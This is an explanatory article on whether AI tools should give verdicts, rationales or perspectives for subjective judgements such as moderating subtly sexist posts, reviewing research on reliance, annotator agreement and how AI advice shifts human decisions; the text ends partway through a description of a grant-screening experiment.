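# When AI should give perspectives or rationales rather than verdicts in subjective judgements

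## Verdicts, rationales and perspectives

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them judge things, from whether a scan shows a tumour to whether to leave a job. Some of these questions have a *ground truth*, an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and can be used to mark judgements right or wrong. Others call for a *subjective judgement*, on which informed, careful people can differ without any of them being mistaken. For either kind of question, an AI can give an answer, give reasons, describe how different people see the question, or help the person work through what they already think. Research on these choices comes mostly from the study of human-computer interaction, and much of it was developed for questions that had right answers.

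### A moderator and an ambiguous remark

A moderator on a book forum might receive a report that a post is sexist because it praises a heroine for her "courage uncommon in a woman". *Just Like Me* (Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2024) used this phrase, quoted from a book, among borderline cases gathered from sites such as Reddit and the Everyday Sexism Project. Other cases included a man at work calling an adult woman a girl, the word "guys" for a mixed group, and the single word "hysterical".

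Researchers call this subtle sexism, meaning discrimination that people often fail to notice, accept as normal or even mistake for kindness. The same tweet can strike one reader as sexist and another as harmless, depending on their values and experiences. Hateful posts hurt people as they spread, but automatic filters have also harmed LGBTQ communities by flagging words that are offensive only in other contexts, and they over-restrict African American English. The moderator still has to either leave the post up or take it down.

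An AI could put at least five different things on the moderator's screen. The wording below is invented for illustration.

| What the AI shows | How it might look for this post |
|---|---|
| A verdict | "Sexist", or a score of 0.8, or "Remove" |
| A verdict with reasons | Sexist, because the phrase treats courage as something women normally lack |
| Evidence for each option | For removing: "uncommon" implies that most women are not brave. For leaving: the member was praising the character, perhaps in the book's own old-fashioned style |
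| Several perspectives | A woman reading the thread may feel that the compliment comes at her expense. The member who wrote it meant admiration. A moderator has to think about how the forum treated similar posts |
| A response to the moderator's own reasoning | The moderator has typed that the post is a compliment and should stay. The AI points out that praise for one woman can slight the rest, and asks whether the forum's rule turns on intent |

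A *verdict* is a single answer an AI gives, such as a label, score, choice or recommendation, regardless of who makes the final decision. A score of 0.8 is therefore a verdict even if the moderator is free to ignore it. A *rationale* is the reasons offered for an answer, and an AI can show it with or without the answer. Ferguson and colleagues put the courage example to GPT-3, an early large language model (LLM, an AI system trained on text to produce text, like the models behind chatbots). It produced both a verdict, that the remark was sexist, and a rationale, that the remark implied "a woman not acting like a woman is admirable". The rationale could be shown without the verdict, but most readers could easily guess the verdict from it.

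A *perspective* is a reading of the case from one party's position or one set of values, with its reasons. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) sorted written assessments of subtle sexism by whether they took the position of the victim, the perpetrator or the decision-maker. They recorded each assessment's stance separately, as sexist, not sexist, "depends" or none. An assessment could combine several perspectives but have only one stance.

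That separation matters for design because evidence for each option is easy to confuse with a set of perspectives. Evidence is grouped by the answer it supports, while perspectives are grouped by who holds them. Two people can want the post removed for quite different reasons, and a list of points for and against removal can come entirely from one person's perspective. A balanced list therefore does not guarantee that the moderator will see a view they had not thought of.

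Until recently, most AI systems sorted cases into categories or produced a number, so there was less choice between giving a verdict and giving a rationale or perspectives. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, illustrate the change with a choice between options A and B. An older model would recommend one of them, while an LLM may argue for both, decline to recommend either, or recommend one with varying arguments and degrees of confidence.

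### Three kinds of task

Whether a verdict makes sense depends on the task. The most useful distinctions between tasks come from *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers on people making decisions with AI help.

Some tasks have outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is another example, because the answer depends on what the defendant does after release, not on what a judge decided. Lai and colleagues call these "discovery" tasks because a model may find patterns that people have missed.

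In "emulation" tasks, people define the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a person or whether a document is about sport. Humans supply the labels, the model learns to reproduce them, and human performance counts as the ceiling. One job can include both emulation and discovery tasks. A doctor who checks a heart rate against an existing standard is doing an emulation task, but finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan is a discovery task, because the answer depends on what is in the patient's body, which the doctor can't observe directly.

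Some tasks have no single answer. Whether a music recommendation is good depends on the listener, and whether language is toxic depends on the person assessing it, whose view is hard for others to refute. Lai and colleagues still think AI can be valuable in these tasks, but they doubt that measures of human performance are the right way to show it.

Rewording a question about a post can change the kind of task it sets. "How many members will report this by tomorrow?" has an answer that the forum can count, and "Would most of a panel of trained labellers call it sexist?" has one that the panel defines. "Is it sexist?" can't be settled in either way. In one toxicity task in the survey, researchers made this kind of switch by asking people to predict the outside consensus on whether a comment was toxic. Such predictions can be marked, but a moderator who disagrees with the panel is wrong about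 the panel's view and may still be right about the remark. Lai and colleagues warn that such conversions need "non-trivial assumptions", and give the example of replacing a matter of taste in films with a forecast of box-office takings. Similarly, a funder who asks which proposal will collect the most citations, rather than which deserves the grant, gets a checkable answer to a different question.

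Subjective judgements also have factual parts, which have right answers. One person explaining the objection to "hysterical" noted that the word goes back to the Greek word for the uterus. A dictionary can confirm this origin, but not whether a given use of the word is sexist. An AI that doesn't distinguish the two claims may make the judgement about sexism seem more factual than it is.

Most of the tasks in the 2021 survey had a right answer. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the field's main aim of making people and AI perform better together, since performance can't be measured without right answers. Predicting reoffending was also a popular task because public datasets were available, whether or not it reflected how AI would actually be used. The survey predates the spread of chatbots, and Aoyagui and colleagues list newer work on relationship advice, creative writing and conflict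 resolution. But in 2025 they still described the conventional approach as treating decisions as if they had a single ground truth. Much of what researchers know about AI advice therefore comes from studies of loans, diagnoses and reoffending. Evidence that reasons make loan officers more accurate doesn't show that they help the moderator, whose decisions have no right answer against which to measure accuracy.

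### Trust and reliance

People often confuse *trust* and *reliance*, two common terms in this literature. Trust is a person's attitude of confidence in the AI, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output, which researchers measure by observing behaviour.

Trust and reliance often diverge. Lai and colleagues list other things that affect reliance, including workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence. A moderator with a long queue, for example, may accept labels they don't much believe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, points out that someone may greatly trust a system simply because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. A high trust score is therefore weak evidence that people are using the advice well.

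*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means departing from it when it is right. A loan officer over-relies on an AI if they approve a loan because it predicted the borrower would repay, and the borrower defaults. The officer under-relies if they overrule the AI and turn away someone who would have repaid. Researchers hope instead for *appropriate reliance*, which in one common definition means that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

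Each of these ideas requires a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations that arise when a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be correct or incorrect "w.r.t. the ground truth". The schemes they compare name these combinations differently, and later researchers have built formulas on them, but none of the names can be applied until someone has determined whether the advice and both answers are correct.

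A moderator who was inclined to leave a post up takes it down after an AI labels it sexist. This is over-reliance only if the label was wrong, and if careful people can disagree about the post, there is no basis for calling the label wrong. A researcher can still record that the moderator changed course after seeing the label, so reliance and trust keep their meaning. But the researcher can no longer conclude that the moderator should not have followed the AI.

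Reliance is harder to define when the AI stops giving verdicts. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to describe a user who accepts an LLM's argument for a recommendation but does not follow the recommendation. If the screen shows three perspectives and no answer, the moderator has no recommendation to follow, though one of the perspectives may have changed their mind completely.

The underlying worry remains. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance becomes harder to detect and perhaps more serious when people defer to LLMs on life choices, creative decisions or ethical questions, because uncritical agreement can shape a person's well-being, identity and autonomy. They define over-reliance to include handing over decisions that a person ought not to hand over, as well as following wrong answers. That part of the definition applies even where there is no ground truth, but it depends on a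 view about which decisions people should make for themselves, which counting errors can't provide.

They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies if they use the LLM and do not get the result they wanted. This seems more promising for someone deciding whether to leave a job than for the moderator. The first person can say a year later how things turned out, whereas the moderator's decision affects the poster, the person who complained and everyone else in the thread. But a sensible decision about a job can still turn out badly.

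### Recommending, then explaining

AI advice usually consists of a verdict followed by reasons. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) traces how this design developed. People who built early decision-support systems assumed that users would consider a recommendation and follow it when they should. Instead, many users ignored the recommendations because they did not trust them, and others blindly followed even the wrong ones. Explanations seemed likely to solve both problems, since users who could see why the system had produced an answer could better judge whether to accept it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the resulting pattern as "recommend and defend".

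Lai and colleagues found that the studies they surveyed focused heavily on explanations, and suspected that the supply of new techniques was part of the reason. Some techniques highlight the parts of the input that most affected the prediction. Others present similar past cases, or describe a change that would have altered the prediction, such as an income $10,000 higher for a rejected loan applicant. These mostly explain the model. Highlighting "uncommon" in the forum post would show the moderator which word raised the score, but not whether the remark is sexist. An LLM's rationale reads more like an argument about the remark itself, which is closer to what a moderator needs. However, it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that users are often unaware of this.

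Studies of AI-assisted decisions have mostly tested systems that give the person an answer. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviewed 105 articles and identified 131 distinct sequences of interaction between person and machine. In 67 of them, the AI's answer appeared together with the problem, before the person had recorded any view. In another 28, the person made a first judgement and then saw the AI's. Extra information, such as an explanation or a confidence value, came with the answer in 81% of the first group and 68% of the second. In only six sequences did the AI guide the person through a dialogue. The review covers studies up to June 2023, so it includes little work on modern chatbots, but it gives a fair picture of earlier research.

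Doubts grew when research suggested that many people did not engage with the explanations enough for their decisions to improve. Miller thinks the problem is more basic than the quality of the explanations, and illustrates it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision, confident or not, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the points for and against it. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and a user who disagrees with the recommendation and finds the reasons unconvincing gets little further help. Miller argues that the recommendation takes control away from the person deciding and does not fit the way people reason, which is to form a few hypotheses and look for evidence on each. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", provides that evidence without recommending a decision.

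This argument does not depend on the question being subjective. Miller's running example is medical diagnosis, where there is a fact about what is wrong with the patient. Aoyagui and colleagues have a different reason for wanting something other than a recommender. They argue that where several answers are defensible, any argument the AI produces is one more potentially biased perspective, useful for bringing up what the person had not considered, sometimes as a devil's advocate. A designer could accept either argument without the other. For example, the argument from Aoyagui and colleagues gives no reason to object to AI verdicts on loans, but Miller's might.

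Miller would keep recommendations for some decisions. Evaluative AI is meant for infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. A moderator who has to clear two hundred reports before the end of a shift is accountable but doesn't have that time.

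## Testing whether a task has one right answer, and choosing what to measure

A designer can test whether a task has one right answer by having several people judge the same items independently, calculating how far they agree, having them judge the items again later, and reading their reasons. The result determines which measures can show whether an AI helps.

### How far people agree

The people judging should not see each other's answers, or an AI's. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studied people labelling events in ambiguous videos. It warns that higher agreement may mean people stopped differing over trivial matters, such as exactly when an event begins, or that they dropped meaningful differences.

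Measured agreement also depends on who judges. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, although the task and guidelines stayed the same. Most of the variation came from which annotators worked on a batch, not from the texts. A forum that tests a question on only its three most like-minded moderators may therefore conclude that it has one right answer, even if the rest of the team would dispute that answer.

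The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two people give the same label. But two people who rarely call anything sexist will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two moderators label 100 posts and agree on 90. If each calls half the posts sexist, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If each calls only ten posts sexist, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) notes that some researchers report a second statistic alongside kappa when one label is much more common than the others. James also recommends giving a confidence interval.

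Cohen's kappa compares two people who have labelled the same items. For a team of ten in which not everyone sees every post, *Krippendorff's alpha* is more practical:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of people and with missing labels. On a five-point scale, a researcher can also make a disagreement between 1 and 5 count for more than one between 4 and 5.

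No value of kappa or alpha separates tasks that have a right answer from tasks that don't. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which moderators of a large Reddit forum disagreed about 23% of 222 comments, which gave a kappa of 0.46. Some researchers would call that "moderate" agreement, but James points out that others reject such thresholds, particularly for subjective tasks. Low agreement can come from vague instructions or poor training as well as from real differences of view. High agreement doesn't prove that people are right, because annotators can all misread the guidelines in the same way (*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, 2022).

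### Asking the same people again

Suppose ten moderators judge two posts, the "courage uncommon in a woman" post and one that just says "hysterical", and six of them call each post sexist. A month later they judge both posts again. Nine repeat their answer on the courage post, but only five do on "hysterical". Five is about what we would expect if the moderators had tossed a coin both times, so their disagreement over "hysterical" looks like noise. Coin-flipping would produce nine or more repeats only about once in a hundred tries, so their disagreement over the courage post looks stable.

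To see this, the researcher has to match each person's two answers. If one moderator stops calling the courage post sexist, the new split is 5 to 5. The split on "hysterical" can also become 5 to 5 if three moderators change in one direction and two in the other. If the researcher only recounted the votes, the two posts would look the same.

The two posts need different treatment. Taking the majority label for the courage post would hide a real difference of view, so an AI could show the team both readings, though the team would still need a rule or a vote to decide what happens to the post. For "hysterical", the moderators probably need a better question. They may have been guessing whether the member was insulting a woman or calling a joke funny, and they might be able to tell from the rest of the thread. An AI that presented this split as two schools of thought would be inventing them.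 If context and a clearer rule don't help, combining several judgements will reduce the noise.

Both patterns appear in real data. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reversed order after a long delay. On average, their ratings moved by a third of a point or less, but different people's overall ratings correlated at only 0.467. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found something closer to noise. Annotators' ratings of how subjective a text was barely correlated at first. When two of them rated some of the texts again, their new ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier ratings.

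Ten people's answers on one post are not much evidence, though. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 contested items in each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 74% of the time and agreed with one another 67% of the time. If each moderator has a three-in-four chance of repeating an answer, nine or more out of ten will do so on about a quarter of posts, and five or fewer will on about one post in thirteen. A designer should therefore test a few dozen posts of the same kind before deciding how the AI should handle that kind.

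The subject of a task also did not reliably predict how consistent people would be. The workers gave the same answer again about as often when judging whether a text was offensive (74%) as when judging whether one sentence follows from another (73%), a question most researchers treat as objective.

Memory can make people look more consistent than they are. A moderator may remember a phrase as striking as "courage uncommon in a woman" and repeat the earlier answer without reconsidering it. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 language-processing papers, out of more than 80,000, that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. Where the papers made the timing clear, annotators usually judged the item again in the same session. Two studies that varied the time between judgements found that people became less consistent as it increased. Waiting a month is safer than waiting an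 hour, and it also helps to mix the repeated posts with new ones and change their order. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same moral questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only their order.

A long gap creates the opposite problem, because people may change their minds for good reasons before they answer again. They may also switch because they are torn between the options. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, over three to five sessions. People changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven considerations favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the considerations were evenly balanced. So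 a moderator who keeps switching may be weighing a close case carefully, and a list of the considerations might help them more than a clearer rule.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones by comparing how often people disagree with each other and with themselves. An item should be subjective if people disagree only with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. To check this, two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their categories did not match the measured agreement. The repeat test can therefore show that a disagreement lasts, but not that the question is subjective.

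### Reading the reasons and separating out the facts

Some disagreements last because one person keeps making the same mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as the sum of several parts:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + lasting tendencies of the person + passing influences

Fatigue and distraction are temporary and make the same person answer differently on different days, while the effects of expertise and bias last. In one illustration, an annotator without medical expertise gives the same wrong answer twice, rejecting the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Chew and colleagues also have a version of the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech, in which each person can have their own true answer, and a way to check which version fits the data better.

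Reasons help to tell a lasting mistake from a lasting difference of view. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels and later to judge whether the explanations were valid. They count differing labels as legitimate variation if the reasons are valid, and as errors if they are not. Suppose one moderator leaves the courage post up because the phrase comes from the book. Anyone can check whether the phrase is there, and the reason fails if it isn't. Another moderator leaves the post up because well-meant praise deserves the benefit of the doubt. Colleagues can reject that reason, but they can't show that it is mistaken.

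Designers can find these differences more easily if they separate questions of fact from questions of value before asking them. The questions of fact include whose words these are, whether the forum has removed similar posts, and whether the written rule mentions intent. The questions of value include whether a well-meant slight counts as sexist and how much weight to give the person who complained. In the kidney study, participants all received the same facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and the chance of rejection, so they mainly had to decide how much each fact should count.

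Different questions about the same text can produce quite different levels of agreement. In one of the batches with low agreement in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, annotators agreed more about whether an argument left something out than about whether the missing part was a premise or the conclusion. One person's answers can also be more consistent on some questions than on others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. A designer who finds this pattern can let the AI answer the questions people agree on for good reason, and treat only the rest as open.

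### Predicting disagreement in advance

Nobody can run this test on every new post. Some systems instead predict which posts people will disagree about.

Koshy and colleagues built Venire for volunteer moderators on Reddit. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote on a new comment. Venire uses these predictions to calculate the chance that two randomly chosen moderators would disagree. If the model predicts that neither side will get 70% of the votes, Venire recommends a panel. Any moderator can then vote, without seeing the earlier votes first, and the majority decides.

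The predictions were only modestly accurate. Among 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, the model identified 3-to-2 splits with 73% accuracy. About 30% of the comments were split this way, so always predicting a clearer majority would have been right about 70% of the time. Koshy and colleagues then had crowdworkers apply a real forum's rule against rudeness. The model predicted their disagreements with 62% accuracy, about as well as the crowdworkers did themselves.

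In simulations, panels still brought decisions closer to the majority view of all the raters. With the toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of comments to a three-person panel worked about as well as sending all of them. With the rudeness rule, it took around 60%. It helped most to send comments on which the first moderator's decision differed from the predicted majority. Choosing comments by predicted disagreement alone did not bring decisions closer to the majority view.

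If a team is split 6 to 4, a moderator picked at random will take the minority view 40% of the time, and a random panel of three will do so 33% of the time. So when a disagreement is stable, a small panel's decision still depends heavily on who happens to vote. The panel does let moderators find out that they disagree, and several of those interviewed thought this could lead them to revise a rule. One pointed out, though, that a decision that takes three days may come too late to matter.

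The six moderators who tried Venire started panels when they were unsure, and most also considered starting one when the model's predictions of their colleagues' votes differed from their own decision. But one said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably go with the model, which would mean treating its prediction as a verdict.

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. The designer first runs a model on posts with known labels and scores how badly each known label fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. The designer then finds the score that 90% of these posts do not exceed. If that score is 0.7, the system gives a new post every label that scores 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.3. A post with an 80% probability of "sexist" and 20% of "not sexist" gets one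 label, while a post with probabilities of 60% and 40% gets both. If the new posts resemble the old ones, about 90% of the sets will contain the right label.

For a subjective judgement, the "right label" is just the label the designer used at the start. If that was the majority's label, the 90% figure applies to the majority's view, and the sets may often leave out the minority's. A set of two labels also doesn't prove that people disagree, since the model may be bad at judging that kind of post.

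There is some evidence that a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on four content moderation datasets, using the scores behind conformal prediction rather than the sets of labels it produces. All the models were less certain about posts on which people disagreed more. But the models sometimes chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, and in those cases the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A model's confidence in an answer is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with it.

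### Where the reliance formulas fail

For tasks with a right answer, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, give clear formulas:

over-reliance = cases where the AI was wrong and the person gave the same answer ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong

under-reliance = cases where the AI was right and the person gave a different answer ÷ all cases where the AI was right

Raees and Papangelis define the same terms differently. They divide by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and they count as over-reliance only the cases where the AI led the person to give up a correct answer.

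The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a loan officer makes 100 decisions with an AI that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Before seeing the AI's answers, the officer disagrees with 13 of the wrong ones and 12 of the right ones. After seeing them, the officer gives up 5 of the 13 correct views and keeps 8 of the 12 incorrect ones. The officer ends up agreeing with 12 of the AI's wrong answers, the 7 they already shared and the 5 they switched to.

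| | Le and colleagues | Raees and Papangelis |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 12 of 20, or 60% | 5 of 25, or 20% |
| Under-reliance | 8 of 80, or 10% | 8 of 25, or 32% |

The officer follows the AI too readily according to one pair of formulas and ignores it too often according to the other. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a newer measure that avoids confusing influence with coincidence. It measures how often the person switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right (here 4 of 12 cases). A companion measure is how often the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong (8 of 13).

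Coincidence matters even more when the AI doesn't show its answer. Le and colleagues also applied their formulas to participants who saw evidence but never saw the AI's prediction. Those participants could still match a wrong prediction, which would raise the over-reliance figure. Le and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the result as agreement.

To apply any of these formulas to the courage post, a researcher would have to treat some answer, such as the majority's, as correct. Suppose the AI gives the majority's label to all ten moderators. The four who disagree, and would still disagree a month later, would count as under-relying if they kept their view and as relying appropriately if they dropped it. An AI that persuaded all four to change their view would get a perfect score. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures on classification tasks with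 fixed answers, and that generative AI may need different ones.

### What to measure instead

A designer can still measure how much an AI changes people's decisions. The simplest way is to record each person's judgement before and after they see the AI's output, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review did. For scores, the designer can calculate how far the person moved towards the AI's score. A grant reviewer who first gives a proposal 4, sees the AI give it 8 and settles on 6 has moved half the distance. But people also change their answers without any AI. If 30% of moderators change their answer after seeing the AI's output, and 20% of a comparison group change theirs after judging again without it, the AI accounts for about 10 of those 30 percentage points.

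Another way is to give different people opposite verdicts at random. Suppose that 70% choose an option after a verdict for it and 30% choose it after a verdict against it. The verdict accounts for a gap of 40 points, though nobody can call either group wrong. At least 40% of people would therefore have chosen differently had they seen the other verdict. A third group that sees no verdict shows which verdict had the larger effect. If 65% of that group choose the option, the verdict for it added only 5 points, while the verdict against it took away 35. Good reasons may have persuaded people, so a large gap isn't necessarily bad. It is more worrying if the AI's verdict depends on something arbitrary, such as how the person worded the question.

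The *spread* of final judgements shows whether people's judgements are becoming more alike. If moderators split 6 to 4 without an AI and 9 to 1 with it, they disagree less when they use it. For "hysterical" this may be an improvement, because the disagreement was mostly noise. For the courage post it probably means that some moderators have given up a view they would otherwise have kept. The designer needs the results of the repeat test to tell these cases apart. Whether more agreement is useful also depends on the system's purpose. A forum wants its moderators to apply a rule in the same way, but a funder that pays for five independent reviews doesn't want all five to repeat the AI's opinion.

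Influence and spread are weak evidence of whether a decision is good for the person making it. Another check is to compare the decision with values the person stated beforehand. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes what people prefer to do in a case from the moral values behind it, such as putting equality before efficiency. Someone deciding whether to leave a job could rank income, free time and interesting work before talking to the AI, and the designer could later compare that ranking with the decision. Keswani and colleagues asked some of their participants to rank the features of the kidney patients, and compared the rankings with the weights that their choices implied. A mismatch isn't always a failure, because a hard case can teach people that they care about something they left off the list.

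A designer can also ask independent raters to score people's reasons. The raters might check whether the person got the facts right, considered who would be affected and answered the best objection. They should not know which version of the AI the person used. People should write their reasons with the AI's output out of sight, or the raters may score the AI's prose instead. Raters may also prefer reasons for their own side, so the designer should check how well they agree with each other. The low kappas in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that even trained researchers can find this kind of sorting difficult.

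A *sense of ownership* is whether people feel that a decision was their own. Raees and Papangelis recommend measuring how people take ownership of decisions, and found that studies rarely measure the related loss of agency. A questionnaire can ask whether the person could defend the decision without mentioning the AI, and whether they would take responsibility if it went badly. But ownership, like trust, is a feeling, and people may feel that a decision was entirely theirs even when a different verdict from the AI would have reversed it. It is therefore worth measuring the AI's influence alongside ownership.

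*Time taken* is easy to record but hard to interpret. Extra time can mean that people are thinking more carefully, or that the screen is confusing. In the kidney study, people who took longer to choose were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder. Whatever the reason, slower decisions add to the workload. An extra minute on each of two hundred reports adds more than three hours to a moderator's shift.

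## What a verdict does to people's judgement, with and without reasons

When people follow an AI too readily, the usual remedy is to have it explain its answers. If this works, people should accept more of the AI's good answers and fewer of its bad ones. If the reasons mainly persuade, people will simply follow the AI more often. To tell which happens, researchers have to compare the same verdict with and without reasons. It also helps to know how much the verdict alone influences people.

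### Bare suggestions and the labels people choose

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave people suggested answers without reasons. They mainly used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crowdworkers read each quote and chose which of 20 themes it touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. The task had no right answer. When 15 people independently labelled some of the quotes beforehand, their agreement was low to moderate, depending on the theme.

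The experiment involved 410 people, with five labelling each quote. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlights already in place on the form. Anyone could ignore the suggestions.

A majority of the five people chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when they worked unaided, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they saw its picks. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's picks unaided and between 28% and 38% when they saw them. The note about AI made little difference, since the results for the group that saw it fell within the same ranges.

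The workers who saw suggestions do not seem to have been careless. They failed simple test questions about as often as the unaided group and spent longer on each quote (66 to 79 seconds, against 54), though part of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. They said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. A manager looking only at effort and confidence would have concluded that the suggestions were working well.

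But the suggestions changed the findings. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, appearing in 4 of the 200 quotes. With suggestions from GPT-4, it appeared in 19 and tied for second most common. A health department could reasonably plan a different campaign based on each result, and there is no ground truth to show which is correct.

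Testing a model against labels from people who have seen its suggestions can also inflate its score. Schroeder and colleagues calculated an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the model picks more of the themes that people chose and fewer that they didn't. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided majority. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when measured against the majority of people who had seen its suggestions. For one theme, about trust and relationships with community organisations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The average score of Llama, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

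Using a second model to check the first would not have helped much, because GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unaided people. It is safer to have people label some items without seeing any suggestion, and to score the model only on those.

This doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. Crowdworkers new to a list of 20 themes may have overlooked some that applied, and may have learned from the suggestions what to look for. Schroeder and colleagues leave this possibility open, and note that experts or members of the community might respond differently. Either way, asking people to approve a model's answer won't show what they think about a quote.

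### Advice on a moral dilemma

People might hold more firmly to their views on whether to kill someone than to their judgements in a tedious task like labelling quotes. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with a well-known dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. Utilitarians, who want the greatest good for the greatest number, would tend to push the stranger, while followers of Kant object to using a person merely as a means to an end. Philosophers still disagree, so the task had no right answer.

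Participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person, then judged whether pushing the stranger was right. The advice came from real ChatGPT answers of December 2022, when the chatbot would argue for either side depending on the wording of the question. Half the versions included ChatGPT's argument, and the rest gave only the sentence of advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who could later recall the advice and who gave it.

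| Source and form of the advice | Would push, after advice to push | Would push, after advice not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The gap measures the verdict's influence, since people were randomly assigned the advice they read. It was slightly larger when the advice came without an argument, but none of the differences between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant. With about 160 people in each of the eight groups, though, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

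Nobody judged the dilemma without advice, so the results don't show which advice had more influence. In other studies, most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, which suggests the advice to push changed more minds.

These gaps are probably larger than a designer would see with most questions. Krügel and colleagues chose this dilemma because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it in earlier work. Their participants also had nothing at stake. The arguments were a few sentences long and came from an early chatbot, and newer models may argue more persuasively. Still, a designer can't assume that an AI will stop swaying people on moral questions if it leaves out its arguments, because a single sentence of advice was enough to sway these participants.

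### Rejecting proposals on objective and subjective grounds

Adding arguments to a verdict did increase its influence in a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 228 people to screen 48 real proposals from a 2024 competition on health equity. The 72 they counted as experts were staff, reviewers and other affiliates of the programme, and the other 156 were mostly students.

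A proposal had to meet five criteria. The programme's staff regarded three as objective: whether it had reached at least the prototype stage, whether it addressed the competition's question and whether it used technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. So only part of the task had right answers, because no fact settles whether a proposal deserves someone's time.

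Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, and that recommendation with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. In every condition, screeners could read the whole application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

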